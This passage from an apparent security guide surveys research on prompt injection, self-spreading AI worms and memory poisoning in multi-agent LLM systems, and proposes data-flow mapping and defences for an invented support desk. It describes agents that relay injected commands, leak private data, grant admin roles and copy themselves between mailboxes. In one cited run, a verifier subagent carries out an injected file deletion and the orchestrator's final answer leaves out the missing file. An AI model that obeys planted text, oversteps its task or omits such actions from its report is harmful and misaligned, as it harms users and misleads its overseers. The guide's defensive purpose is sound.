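| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% |

Flash Lite's low rate probably reflects limited ability more than resistance, since it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the system they target.

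Wang and Mannby tested two off-the-shelf coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found a problem that strong models don't remove. Each agent answered questions about invented facts using a folder of files that held the true record and one or more forged ones. Every forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that all genuine records had, both signs that it was false. The strong model sometimes searched the folder itself and sometimes delegated the search to a cheaper model from the same company. The researchers counted how many of 180 facts the system answered with the forged version.

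| Product and forgery | Strong model searches | Weaker model alone | Strong model delegates to weaker | Strong model delegates to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forgeries together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did no harm when the helper was as strong as the orchestrator, so the harm appears to come mainly from using a weaker helper. This holds only for forgeries that the strong model can spot. A notice saying the earlier record had been amended fooled Codex's strong model on 172 of 180 facts even without a helper. Repeated trials on the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

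The helpers' reports suggest how the protection was lost. In the Claude Code trials with five forgeries, the strong model noticed the missing reference line every time it opened the forged file itself. The helper's report mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 trials. The orchestrator gave the false answer after 21 of those 96 reports, and after 54 of the 84 that left the problem out. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't control what the helpers wrote. They found no such link for the false expert note.

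These forgeries were knowledge poisoning. Wang and Mannby also planted open instructions to automated readers, and the models resisted those instructions everywhere the researchers tried them. A desk that uses a cheap model for A and a strong one for B should expect the same pattern. B may ignore a command relayed by A but still believe a relayed claim that the refund period is one year, because A's summary has dropped the clues that a customer made it up.

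### From a weak agent to a stronger one

Some chains give an attacker access rights as well as influence. AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, published such a case in Now Assist, the AI platform of ServiceNow, whose products companies use to handle support tickets and internal records. Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another when a task exceeds their own abilities. Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of security research, found that three defaults made this possible in the configuration he examined. The default model supported it, the platform put agents that served the same chat channel in one team, and it marked each published agent as discoverable.

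Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One reads and categorises tickets, and the other can read, create and change records. He also created a user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anybody else's. Through this account he submitted a ticket. In its description he told any agent reading it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the new one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself. When the administrator had an agent process the ticket, the system followed these instructions. The user could then open their own ticket and read the restricted contents. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

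All four conditions held here. The categorising agent passed the request on, the agents communicated in free text, and the record agent complied. The record agent could also do what the attacker couldn't, because Now Assist agents run by default with the rights of the person who started the conversation. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by e-mail. He published a demonstration but no success rate, and his company sells a product for detecting such behaviour. But ServiceNow confirmed to him that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. In The Hacker News (2025), Costello called it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

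Access control on a database doesn't stop an injection from passing between models and leaking private data. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) tested an orchestrator with a notification agent, which sends e-mails, and an SQL agent, which turns questions into database queries. The SQL agent could read a private table of employees' social security numbers only for users with permission. The researchers put an injection into a department-name field in the public table. When an authorised user asked a harmless question that retrieved the field, the injection could make the SQL agent fetch the private numbers and return them with a request to forward them. The orchestrator passed this request to the notification agent, which e-mailed the numbers to an attacker who had no access to the private table.

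Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in one version for an attacker who knows the database's structure and one for an attacker who doesn't. They tested each version with five user questions and three database sizes, ten times per combination, for 3,000 runs per model. They counted a run as a success only if the right data reached the right address. At least one attack succeeded against four of the five models, and none succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4. Because a single success in 3,000 runs is enough to count a model as vulnerable, the result shows that the route exists but gives little indication of how often it works.

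The same layout also defeats a defence that works well for a single agent. CaMeL splits an agent into a planning model, which writes a program from the user's request without seeing any outside data, and a quarantined model, which reads the data but can't call tools, so untrusted text can't add steps to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents this protection, using GPT-5.2, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained an instruction to also send the data to an outside address.

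The injection did not change the orchestrator's plan or the SQL agent's plan. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated that request as its user's instruction and added a step that e-mailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Each agent kept outside data away from its own planner, but the data became an instruction when it passed from one agent to the next.

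Boundary laundering was rare on MultiAgentDojo. Protecting each agent separately reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every remaining success was boundary laundering. Adding a separate channel for data between agents, a kind of privilege separation, stopped those too. The researchers also proved that the gap exists in any system of two or more agents that call one another as tools, if at least one tool returns untrusted text and the agents are flexible enough to pass the result of one call into another. In such a system, some user request will put untrusted text into an agent's instructions, even when each agent is secure by itself. How often users make such a request depends on the application.

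### From a writer to a checker

A recursive injection can also target a checker such as the desk's C. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts to make models print a set phrase. An appendix gives a harmless example of how an attacker can reach the checker through the writer.

In the first call, the application asks a model to say something positive about whatever the user enters. The user splits an instruction into fragments and asks the model to act as a program that prints them in a certain order. The model's output then ends with a request to repeat a set phrase. In a second call, the application asks whether this output contains offensive content, yes or no, and places the output after the question. The checking model repeats the set phrase instead of answering yes or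 no.

The checker received text only from the writer, and the user never had access to the second call. The example is a 2023 illustration without a success rate, and Schulhoff and colleagues conclude from the wider competition only that checking one model's output with another isn't foolproof. Any model used as a checker reads text that the model it checks can influence. The result at the support desk also depends on the ordinary code behind C. Code that holds a reply only when C answers "hold" will send the reply after any unexpected answer, while code that releases a reply only when C answers exactly "send" will hold the reply.

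Having the checker reread the source doesn't necessarily help. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for a summary of a web page that contained an injected instruction to delete a file. One subagent fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the summary. A second subagent, assigned to verify this work, fetched the page again, confirmed that the headings and topics were right, and also carried out the deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports, and its final answer didn't mention the missing file. This is one run, but it shows why two models that read the same page don't provide independent protection.

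### What happens over longer chains

If every model in a chain relays an injection with the same probability γ, and the last one obeys with probability η, an injection that has to pass through N models succeeds with probability

γᴺ⁻¹ × η

With the desk's invented rates, a chain of three models would have a success rate of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4%, compared with 2% for two. *SynChain* (2026) uses this approximation for agents that operate a computer through a series of subtasks. Its attacks collapsed beyond three steps in all three frameworks it tested. The paper uses the formula to argue why success falls quickly, not to predict the exact rate. The formula fails, for instance, for self-reproducing injections such as Prompt Infection, which make each model copy them.

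False statements can spread between models much further than commands. In a simulation by Wang and Mannby, an attacker argued with a worker model until it adopted a wrong answer, and the worker then wrote a report for a third model, the aggregator. The aggregator, which saw neither the attack nor the original source, repeated the error in 751 of the 757 trials where the worker had been fooled. The result held for five aggregators from three companies, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which the researchers could hardly ever fool by arguing with them directly. When the aggregators also received the source, none made an error in 780 trials.

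The aggregators had one report and nothing to compare it with, so repeating it was sensible. A long chain of models may weaken an injected command, but it will pass on a false refund period as long as each model sees only the previous model's output. The desk's model B is better placed than these aggregators to catch the error if its prompt also includes the help article with the thirty-day rule.

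Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, report higher figures for commands. They attacked a financial-analysis system of six agents with 50 texts for each of 14 kinds of injection. Injections carried in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time on average. Assessors should use this number cautiously, because for each kind of attack the researchers report only the highest rate among the three models they tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). They also don't separate how often the agents relayed an injection from how often they obeyed it.

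### Draw the map and mark the boundaries

All of these routes are easy to miss in a list of components, because each component works as its developer intended, but a diagram of where text goes shows them. Triedman and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a directed graph, with agents as points and their connections as arrows. A data-flow map for a security assessment needs the same structure with more detail.

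1. Draw a box for every model call. If the application calls one model twice with different prompts, it gets two boxes. Include calls that users never see, such as those that rewrite a search query, choose a tool, summarise a long conversation or judge an answer. Write the model's name in the box, because a cheap model often reads the outside text for a strong one.
2. Add the stores, forms, mailboxes, tools and people that supply text to those calls or receive text from them.
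3. Draw an arrow for every text that ends up in a prompt. Error messages, status reports and tool descriptions need arrows too, as do replies that the application saves. Label each arrow with its format: free text, a number, or a choice from a fixed list.
4. Mark every source that an outsider can write to. Then mark every call that reads from a marked source or from a marked call through a free-text arrow. Repeat until no new marks appear.
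5. Beside each call, list what it can do and whose rights it uses. The list should include private data that the call can read and people who will trust its output, as well as its tools.
6. Mark a trust boundary on each arrow that carries outsiders' text into a call that can do something those outsiders can't.

Step 4 usually marks almost everything because, as Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, one untrusted tool is enough to affect the instructions of other agents. The useful distinctions come from the lists in step 5. Paul and Nandy define an agent's trust boundary as the set of other agents that may send it messages. That set belongs on the map, but it isn't enough for finding hijacks, because a permitted sender can pass on an attacker's text. In the ServiceNow case, the two agents were on the same team and the platform allowed them to message each other.

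That case also shows that if a platform lets agents find one another while they run, the map needs an arrow between every pair the platform allows to connect, even if no developer planned for them to work together. Blocking some of those connections can be the easiest improvement. AppOmni advises companies to put agents in separate teams by task, so that an agent that reads tickets can't reach one that changes records.

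| Arrow at the support desk | Outsiders' text in it | What the receiver can do that the writer can't | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket to A | The customer's own words | Write a summary that B reads as a colleague's work | Yes |
| A's summary to B | The customer's words, rewritten | Issue refunds | Yes |
| Store to B | Other customers' tickets and B's earlier replies | Issue refunds and answer a different customer | Yes |
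| B's draft to C | Anything that influenced B | Release or stop a message in the company's name | Yes |
| B's reply to the store | Anything that influenced B | Nothing by itself, but B will read the reply in later sessions | Yes, because of the later reader |
| B's order to the refund function | An order number and an amount | Move money | Yes |
| C's verdict to the mail program | One of two words, if the code accepts nothing else | Send the reply | No |

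The refund order contains no free text, and an order number can't carry an instruction. The order still deserves attention because an attacker may already control the decision to send it.

A map drawn from memory will have gaps, so the team should check it against the running system. Someone submits a ticket containing an invented word and the false 37-day refund period, then searches the saved prompts of every call for both. The word will appear where a prompt includes the customer's text unchanged, and the number is more likely to survive a paraphrase. If either appears in a prompt that the map doesn't connect to the ticket form, the map is missing an arrow.

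The map gives the team a list of paths to test, each running from a source that outsiders control to something they want. Two paths at the desk lead from a customer's ticket to the refund function. On the path through A, the invented rates give a poisoned ticket a single 2% chance of working. On the path through the store, one planted ticket in the earlier invented test caused about 60 wrong decisions a month until somebody noticed. The first attack uses an instruction and the second a false fact, and real measurements could show that the path through A is worse. If they don't, the desk should work on the arrow from the store to B before changing A's prompt.

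## Check whether an injection can copy itself

The support desk saves model B's replies in its own retrieval store, and the customer receives them in a mailbox that an e-mail assistant may index. If a poisoned ticket makes B repeat the poisoned text in a reply, the store and the mailbox both hold a copy, and any model that retrieves a copy can produce more. The injection is then both stored and recursive, and it can reach people the attacker never wrote to.

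The loop works like this:

1. The attacker gets a text into one store.
2. A model retrieves the text while doing an ordinary task.
3. The model obeys an instruction to include the whole text in whatever it is writing.
4. The application, or its user, sends the result to someone else.
5. The recipient's application saves it, and the loop continues at step 2 with another model.

Copies inside one agent's memory make an injection harder to delete, but only step 4 spreads it to other people. Brodt and colleagues call this spread lateral movement and treat it as a separate stage from persistence.

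### When the copies multiply

An outbreak grows if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. For assistants that exchange messages or documents, a simple estimate is

R = items sent to other stores × retrieval rate × relay rate

An assistant counts as infected if its store holds a working copy of the injection. The first factor is the number of items an infected assistant writes, while the copy stays in its store, that other assistants will save. The retrieval rate is measured over the tasks in which it writes those items, and the relay rate includes only copies that still work.

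Suppose an assistant sends ten items, its search fetches the copy for 30% of them, and the model relays half of what it fetches. Then R = 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and after ten rounds the expected total is 171 infected assistants. Halving the relay rate gives R = 0.75, and the outbreak dies out after reaching four assistants on average, including the first. A defence that stops only half of the copies is therefore enough to end the spread here, though it would look weak against an attacker with one particular victim. It would not be enough if each assistant sent 40 items, because R would still be 3.

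### A worm in the mailbox

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) measured these factors for e-mail assistants. Its attack, Morris II, is named after a worm, or self-spreading program, that crossed the internet in 1988. One part of the hostile e-mail gets the model to accept its instructions, another asks for a copy of the e-mail in the output, and a third sets a harmful task, such as listing private details from other e-mails. The assistant saves incoming mail and retrieves similar messages whenever it drafts a new one. If the hostile e-mail is among them, the draft contains a copy of it and the private details, and the recipient's assistant saves both. The model can't choose the recipient, so the private details go to the user's own correspondents, not to the attacker.

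In a revised version of the study, Cohen and colleagues built mailboxes for 20 Enron employees from the company's publicly archived e-mails, each with 100 real e-mails and one hostile one. With 20 e-mails in the prompt, about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts that Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote contained both a copy of the injection and private data. The researchers counted only exact copies, so the injection may have worked more often.

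Other conditions favoured the attacker. Twenty e-mails are a fifth of each mailbox, and the hostile e-mail resembled much of the company's mail because it began with a paragraph about Enron. In a test where the search returned 70% of the mailbox, it fetched the Enron version 77.1% of the time and a version with a generic greeting 19.5% of the time.

Retrieving more e-mails raises one factor and lowers another. The first version of the study tested this with Gemini Pro on one researcher's mailbox of 50 e-mails.

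| E-mails in the prompt | Hostile e-mail retrieved | Copied with private data, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | 5–10% | 100% |
| 20 to 30 | 20–60% | 40–80% |
| 35 to 50 | 65–100% | 0–30% |

Spread was fastest in the middle row. The figures are rough because the test used only 25 incoming e-mails per setting, but they show that an operator can't estimate R by measuring the retrieval rate with one prompt size and the relay rate with another.

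Cohen and colleagues also passed the injection along chains of 20 employees, using each draft as the next employee's incoming e-mail and counting each transfer as a hop. At the eleventh hop, more than 90% of the drafts still contained both a copy of the injection and private data. By the twentieth, the share was 40% to 80%, depending on the prompt size. The researchers put the hostile e-mail into every prompt themselves, so these tests measured whether the models copied it, not whether a retrieval system would have selected it. With ten e-mails in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied it nearly every time after 20 hops, and Gemini 1.5 Pro copied it 64% of the time.

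The peer-reviewed version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each client infects 20 new ones within one to three days. At the earlier 20% rate, that would take about 100 outgoing e-mails, each to a different person with a similar assistant. Users would also have to send drafts without reading them, because the copied text is visible. An attacker can hide the instructions with invisible characters, but not the leaked data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the researchers' term "zero click" means only that the recipient needn't open an attachment or follow a link. The application must still save, retrieve and process the e-mail automatically.

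Cohen and colleagues' detector, the Virtual Donkey, looks for copying by comparing each draft with the e-mails in the prompt. It raises an alarm if the draft overlaps too much with one of them. It caught every copy in the test data and raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless drafts. If one draft in 10,000 contained a worm, users would see about 150 false alarms for each real one. The detector did less well on a different e-mail archive, and the researchers didn't test it against attackers who know how it works. Such an attacker would try to make the model reword the text each time it spreads.

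### Agents that talk to each other

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied agents that pass text to one another within one application. One agent read a poisoned e-mail, PDF or web page, and others summarised, edited and rewrote the result. The injection was designed so that each agent would pass it on, and the last would carry out the attack and leave the injection out of its answer to the user. The researchers compared this with an injection that gave the second agent an order but did not include an instruction to copy itself further. When agents saw only part of the message history, the version without copying rarely compromised more than two agents, while the self-copying version reached further.

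In tests of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o ignored the injection more often, but when it complied, it copied the text more accurately and made fewer mistakes in the attack. A more capable model can therefore obey an injection less often and still be better at spreading it.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that met in random pairs and remembered their conversations. They infected one agent by replacing its system prompt. The infection reached every agent after 4.7 turns in a town of ten and after 6.3 turns in a town of twenty. Its spread depended on how often agents retrieved the injection from memory. Before each conversation, an agent retrieved three memories, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them on a scale of 1 to 10. The injection contained a line addressed to the rating model, and GPT-4o rated the injection 10. Without that line, the average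 rating was 1.94, and the infection died out after about three turns.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with ideas that spread by persuasion. Six coding agents shared a project. The researchers gave one a system prompt with an ideology and a drive to promote it, and restricted it to sending direct messages. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end. To find effective system prompts, they had a model rewrite them over many generations and kept the ones that spread best.

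Benign ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or in its fellowship programme. When the infected agent could reach only one colleague, who had to persuade the others, the idea usually stopped there. Adding a brief warning about such ideas to the system prompt made agents almost immune.

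### Agents that save it in their files

In the town and in the coding team, the researchers infected the starting agent themselves. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead began with a message that any participant in a shared chat channel could send. They targeted unmodified OpenClaw, the agent platform that Dash and colleagues used in their memory tests. The message gets an agent to write the attacker's text into a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. That text contains instructions to carry out a task each time a session starts and to pass the text on to other agents in its channels. Because the file loads automatically, the retrieval rate is close to 100%.

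Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials with five models, three kinds of harmful task and three routes: a link to a web page, a recommended add-on, or the text itself in a message. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall and in 82% of those using the add-on. The longest chains reached five hops. Most of the losses occurred when a model had to write out the text, because small changes accumulated. A link avoids this because every agent fetches the same page. OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates the agent from the computer, stopped the attack completely, but the researchers found hardly any public configurations with effective controls switched on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that also uses files to persist and crosses between different agent frameworks, so using several products doesn't by itself make a network safe.

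In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated person has a private assistant on OpenClaw, and the assistants have no shared channel. Text moves between them only when their users exchange files, for example when one person's assistant drafts a report that another person's assistant reads. The attacker poisons one file so that an assistant that reads it will remember the attacker's goal, such as promoting a brand or running certain software, and put it into files it writes later.

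The study tested 36 such workflows, each with 3 to 12 people, and ran each one twice per model. Hop 1 is an infection from the original file, and later hops are infections from files that infected assistants wrote.

| Model | Assistants that remembered the goal | Runs reaching hop 1 | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
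| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, chains reached eight hops, and 60–80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna became infected.

These results depend on a server run by the attacker. The remembered instruction tells the assistant to send each new file to that server, which inserts a clean copy of the injection. The researchers also tried an attack without a server, but the injection lost detail at every hop because assistants summarised and paraphrased it. They argue that the assistant still does the copying when a server is used, since it writes the goal and the instruction into the file before sending it. That is partly true, but in the main tests the server repaired damage that would have weakened longer chains. The attack also needs an assistant that is allowed to send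 files to unknown hosts.

The attack also took many test jobs to develop for stronger models, including 4,002 to find the instructions for GPT-5.6 Luna. A search against Grok 4.6 stopped after 571 jobs because of cost, with about 20% of runs reaching a second hop. Luna had looked similarly resistant at that stage, so a failed search on a small budget is weak evidence that a model is immune.

### Sightings outside the laboratory

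None of these studies observed an outbreak among real users. Cohen and colleagues deliberately avoided existing products, and Zhang and colleagues ran real agent software on isolated networks. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites the two closest reports from elsewhere. In the first, OpenAI reported that self-copying injections emerged while it was training its own models against attacks. They copied themselves into e-mails, files and Slack messages, but only through simulated tools. The second is a count of 506 posts with injections aimed at AI readers, which appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The count doesn't establish that any agent passed an injection on.

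Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", which fits this evidence. The attacks are technically possible, but there are no known outbreaks, perhaps partly because few people have assistants that remember, write and send without supervision. That could change quickly. OpenClaw alone had more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026, according to the project's own data.

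### Where the simple calculation fails

The formula for R treats all assistants as average, but in the large simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody and the busiest 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. If every assistant sends ten items and each item has an independent 15% chance of infecting a new assistant, R is 1.5 and about 37% of outbreaks die out by chance. If instead one assistant in five sends 50 items and the others send none, R is still 1.5, but about 88% of outbreaks die out and the rest grow much larger. An operator who tests one quiet account could easily conclude that the injection doesn't spread.

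The formula also counts each item once, even though many people may read the same document. One file written by an assistant running DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Some chains stalled for more than 20 steps and then resumed because the files were still circulating. So clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak if the next file can infect it again.

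Repeated contact also slows the spread, because an item sent to an infected assistant can't create a new infection. In a small group, most items soon go to people whose assistants already have the text. In the large simulations, each assistant infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and that number fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. The number of infected assistants grew by roughly one every two time steps, far more slowly than exponential growth would suggest.

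Averaging the relay rate over different models can hide a group in which an injection can spread. Suppose a quarter of the assistants run a model that relays 80% of the copies, and the others relay none. The average relay rate is 20%, so with ten items and a 30% retrieval rate, R is 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6. But if the vulnerable quarter work for one company and write mainly to each other, R inside that company is close to 10 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

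### Design choices that change each factor

| Factor | Choices that lower it | What they cost |
|---|---|---|
| Items sent to other stores | Have a person read drafts before sending; save only mail from known senders or mail that the user has answered; restrict outgoing connections | Slower work and less context for the assistant |
| Retrieval rate | Put fewer passages in each prompt; keep text that outsiders can influence out of files that load automatically; don't let a model's rating alone decide what it remembers | The assistant sometimes misses a useful passage |
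| Relay rate | Limit replies to short or fixed formats; warn agents about texts that ask for copies; compare output with retrieved text | False alarms, and trouble with legitimate quotation |

Cohen and colleagues suggest the restriction on saved mail, which could act on two factors at once because an e-mail outside the store can't be retrieved. Lee and Tiwari found that putting the sending agent's name in front of each message reduced attack success by only 5% on its own. Combined with special characters marking the agents' text, it stopped every attack they tried. But the marking by itself had also stopped every attack at first, and 76% of attacks succeeded after the researchers adapted the injection, so the combination also needs to be tested against adapted injections.

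The support desk's data-flow map already shows the loop, since B's replies go back into the store that B reads. The team can test it with a harmless marker ticket that asks whoever answers to include the whole ticket text in the reply. B's replies must stay in the store during the test. The team first counts the replies that contain a working copy. It then deletes the original ticket, asks new questions as other customers, and counts again. The second count is needed because a copy may reach one reply but be too damaged to produce another.

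Suppose the marker reaches B's prompt for 30% of questions and B copies it in 10% of those cases. With 500 questions a month, 15 replies a month would carry the text into customers' mailboxes and back into the desk's store. The desk can therefore infect many customers' assistants even if those assistants rarely infect each other.

A false fact can spread the same way without any instruction to copy it. In the invented test described earlier, one planted ticket caused about 60 wrong decisions a month, and every reply that states the false rule adds another copy to the desk's store. A detector that looks for long copied passages would probably miss a single repeated number.

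## Screen the store and remove what got through

Once model B's replies have repeated a planted claim a few times, deleting the original ticket no longer removes the claim from the support desk's store. Stopping a text before it becomes searchable takes much less work, but researchers have neglected that stage. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues surveyed, 42 begin by planting text in the store. Only 4 of the 56 defence studies target that stage, and two of those trace bad answers back after the model has given them. Another 33 defences act during or after the search, and the remaining 19 protect private data.

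### Provenance labels

A provenance label records where a text came from. When a ticket, web page or memory arrives, the application saves the author's account, the route it took, the time and the name of anyone who reviewed it. If a model wrote the text, the label also lists every entry that was in the model's prompt. The application's code has to fill in these fields, because a model could copy a false author name from the text.

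Text written by a model also needs a trust level. A safe rule gives it the lowest level found in its prompt:

trust(output) = min { trust(x) : x in the prompt }

If B reads three help articles and one customer's ticket, its reply counts as customer text. Almost all of B's saved replies will end up at the lowest level. This is inconvenient but accurate, since a customer may have influenced any of them. A staff member can raise a reply's level by reading and approving it.

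Letting the search use the label is safer than printing it in the prompt, because Ye and colleagues' experiments with role tags suggest that a model may respond more to a text's wording than to its markings. *Membrane* (2026) tests a search that uses the label this way, on a memory of past cases that helps to screen requests to an agent. An attacker wrote crafted records straight into the memory. When the researchers gave unvetted records a weight of 0.1, the search stopped returning any of the attacker's records, and the system behaved about as it had before the attack. A weight that low would presumably also hold back genuine new records until somebody vetted them.

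An author's past behaviour is weaker evidence. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes three ways to poison a memory that several agents share, and signals that might reveal each. An agent that writes false information directly may stand out because it writes unusually often or contradicts established facts. To detect hostile text that an honest agent saved from a web page, the application needs a record of where the text came from. An agent that behaves well for a long time before it starts poisoning the memory is the hardest to catch, and detecting it takes statistics on its whole history. A customer can likewise file five honest tickets before a hostile one, so a good record shouldn't raise a ticket's trust level.

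### Limits on format, length and hidden text

A narrow format can leave an attacker nowhere to put injected text. If B's case notes consist of an order number, a product and an outcome chosen from a list, no field can hold a false refund period. But the notes also lose every useful detail that doesn't fit, so B will be worse at handling unusual faults.

Length limits do little against false statements. PoisonedRAG's false passages were about thirty words long, and a limit that excluded them would also exclude most genuine complaints. Length limits help against attacks that need a lot of text, such as a long thread that fills an agent's context window and triggers a summary, or an e-mail like EchoLeak's that covers many subjects to match many questions. The application can cap the number of passages that one document adds to the store, with exceptions for manuals and other long documents that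 staff have checked.

To find hidden text, the application can render a document as an image, read the image with character recognition, and compare the result with the text extracted from the file. Words that appear only in the extracted text were invisible to a human reader. This would have caught the CVs with white text that Akdemir and Levy describe. But collapsed sections and picture descriptions for blind readers are also invisible and often useful, and character recognition makes mistakes, so it is better to flag the difference than to delete it. An attacker can avoid this check by leaving the planted text visible, as it would be in a customer's ticket anyway.

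### Filters that judge the content

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Meaningless characters tuned to score highly in a search have a high perplexity, and ordinary prose has a low one. Zou and colleagues tried filtering by perplexity against PoisonedRAG and found that any threshold that caught most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. Each planted text combined a normal question with a passage written by GPT-4, so it read like everything else in the store. The researchers name cl100k_base as the model that computed the perplexity, but it is a tokeniser, which assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear exactly what they measured. They also deleted exact duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text, but this had no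 effect on the attack because GPT-4 had worded every planted passage differently.

*MemPoison* compares twelve defences on 1,227 test cases and ten models, from Llama 3.1 to GPT-5. In each case, an agent with a memory receives planted text and is later asked a question to test whether its answer matches the attacker's aim. The cases have three levels of difficulty. A direct attack plants one false record, such as a changed server address. A combined attack spreads the claim over several records that are each plausible. A triggered attack plants a record that has no effect until a certain task comes up, such as an instruction about who should receive the month-end report.

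The table gives the results for seven of the defences. The last four columns show how often the agent gave the attacker's answer.

| Defence | Correct answers without an attack | All attacks | Direct | Combined | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Standard perplexity filter | 61.3% | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% |
| Perplexity filter adapted to the test | 93.2% | 30.5% | 20.7% | 28.1% | 37.0% |
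| Filter for unusually novel records | 94.0% | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Search weighted by the source's reliability | 94.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Consistency check on entry | 93.7% | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge on entry | 93.8% | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Combination of several defences | 93.8% | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The standard perplexity filter lowered correct answers by 33 percentage points and the attacker's successes by only 4. The novelty filter did almost nothing against a single false record, presumably because a false version of a familiar fact doesn't look unusual. The consistency check was by far the best single defence against direct attacks, but it needs a true record to compare with, so an attacker who makes the first claim about a new product may get past it.

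The filters probably reduce correct answers by more than the table shows. The runs without an attack contained neither the planted update nor a genuine correction, so they don't show how often the consistency check would reject a true change. At the desk, the first ticket or article to mention a new refund period would contradict the store's existing entries on refunds, whether it was genuine or planted. The test cases were also fixed in advance, so the table doesn't show how well an attacker who knew about the filters would do.

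Filters that look specifically for commands can help too, but they can't recognise a false refund period, which contains none.

### Records that do harm only together

Combined attacks get past entry filters because a filter usually judges one record at a time. At the support desk, one ticket might mention that the shop now has two refund schemes. A second ticket, a week later, might say that the newer scheme covers kitchen appliances, and a third might say that it runs for a year. Each could be an honest customer's remark, and none directly contradicts the help article. If B's search returns all three when someone asks about a coffee machine, together they imply the false rule.

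To analyse such cases, *MemPoison* removes records from the agent's context and measures how much the answer changes. If r is the original answer, Δᵢ is the change after removing record i, and d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ) is the change after removing both i and j, the interaction between the two is

Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ)

Suppose a false answer needs both records, and score a full correction as 1. Removing either record corrects the answer, so Δᵢ = Δⱼ = 1. Removing both also corrects it, for a score of 1, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the records had independent effects, Ω would be 0. If either record were enough by itself, removing one would change nothing, and Ω would be 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. An investigator who removed one record at a time would miss both.

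In the same tests, the filters blocked an average of 40% of direct attacks at entry. Many combined attacks passed the filters but failed later, because in 39% of cases the search didn't return all the fragments together. When it did, they caused the false answer 84% of the time. Losing one fragment can be enough to stop a combined attack, which probably explains why weighting the search by source reliability cut the success rate of combined attacks from 52% to 17% but hardly affected the others. Triggered attacks were the hardest to stop, and 47% of them still caused the attacker's answer.

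An agent can ask the user to approve each new memory. This works best if a separate window shows the exact text and its source, with a button to approve it. A question in the chat is easier to abuse, because a planted instruction can be written to take effect when the user gives a common reply, as in the tests by Dash and colleagues. Reviewing memories also takes attention, and someone who has approved ten harmless notes will probably approve the eleventh. Users, like filters, can miss an attack split across several notes, because each fragment looks harmless.

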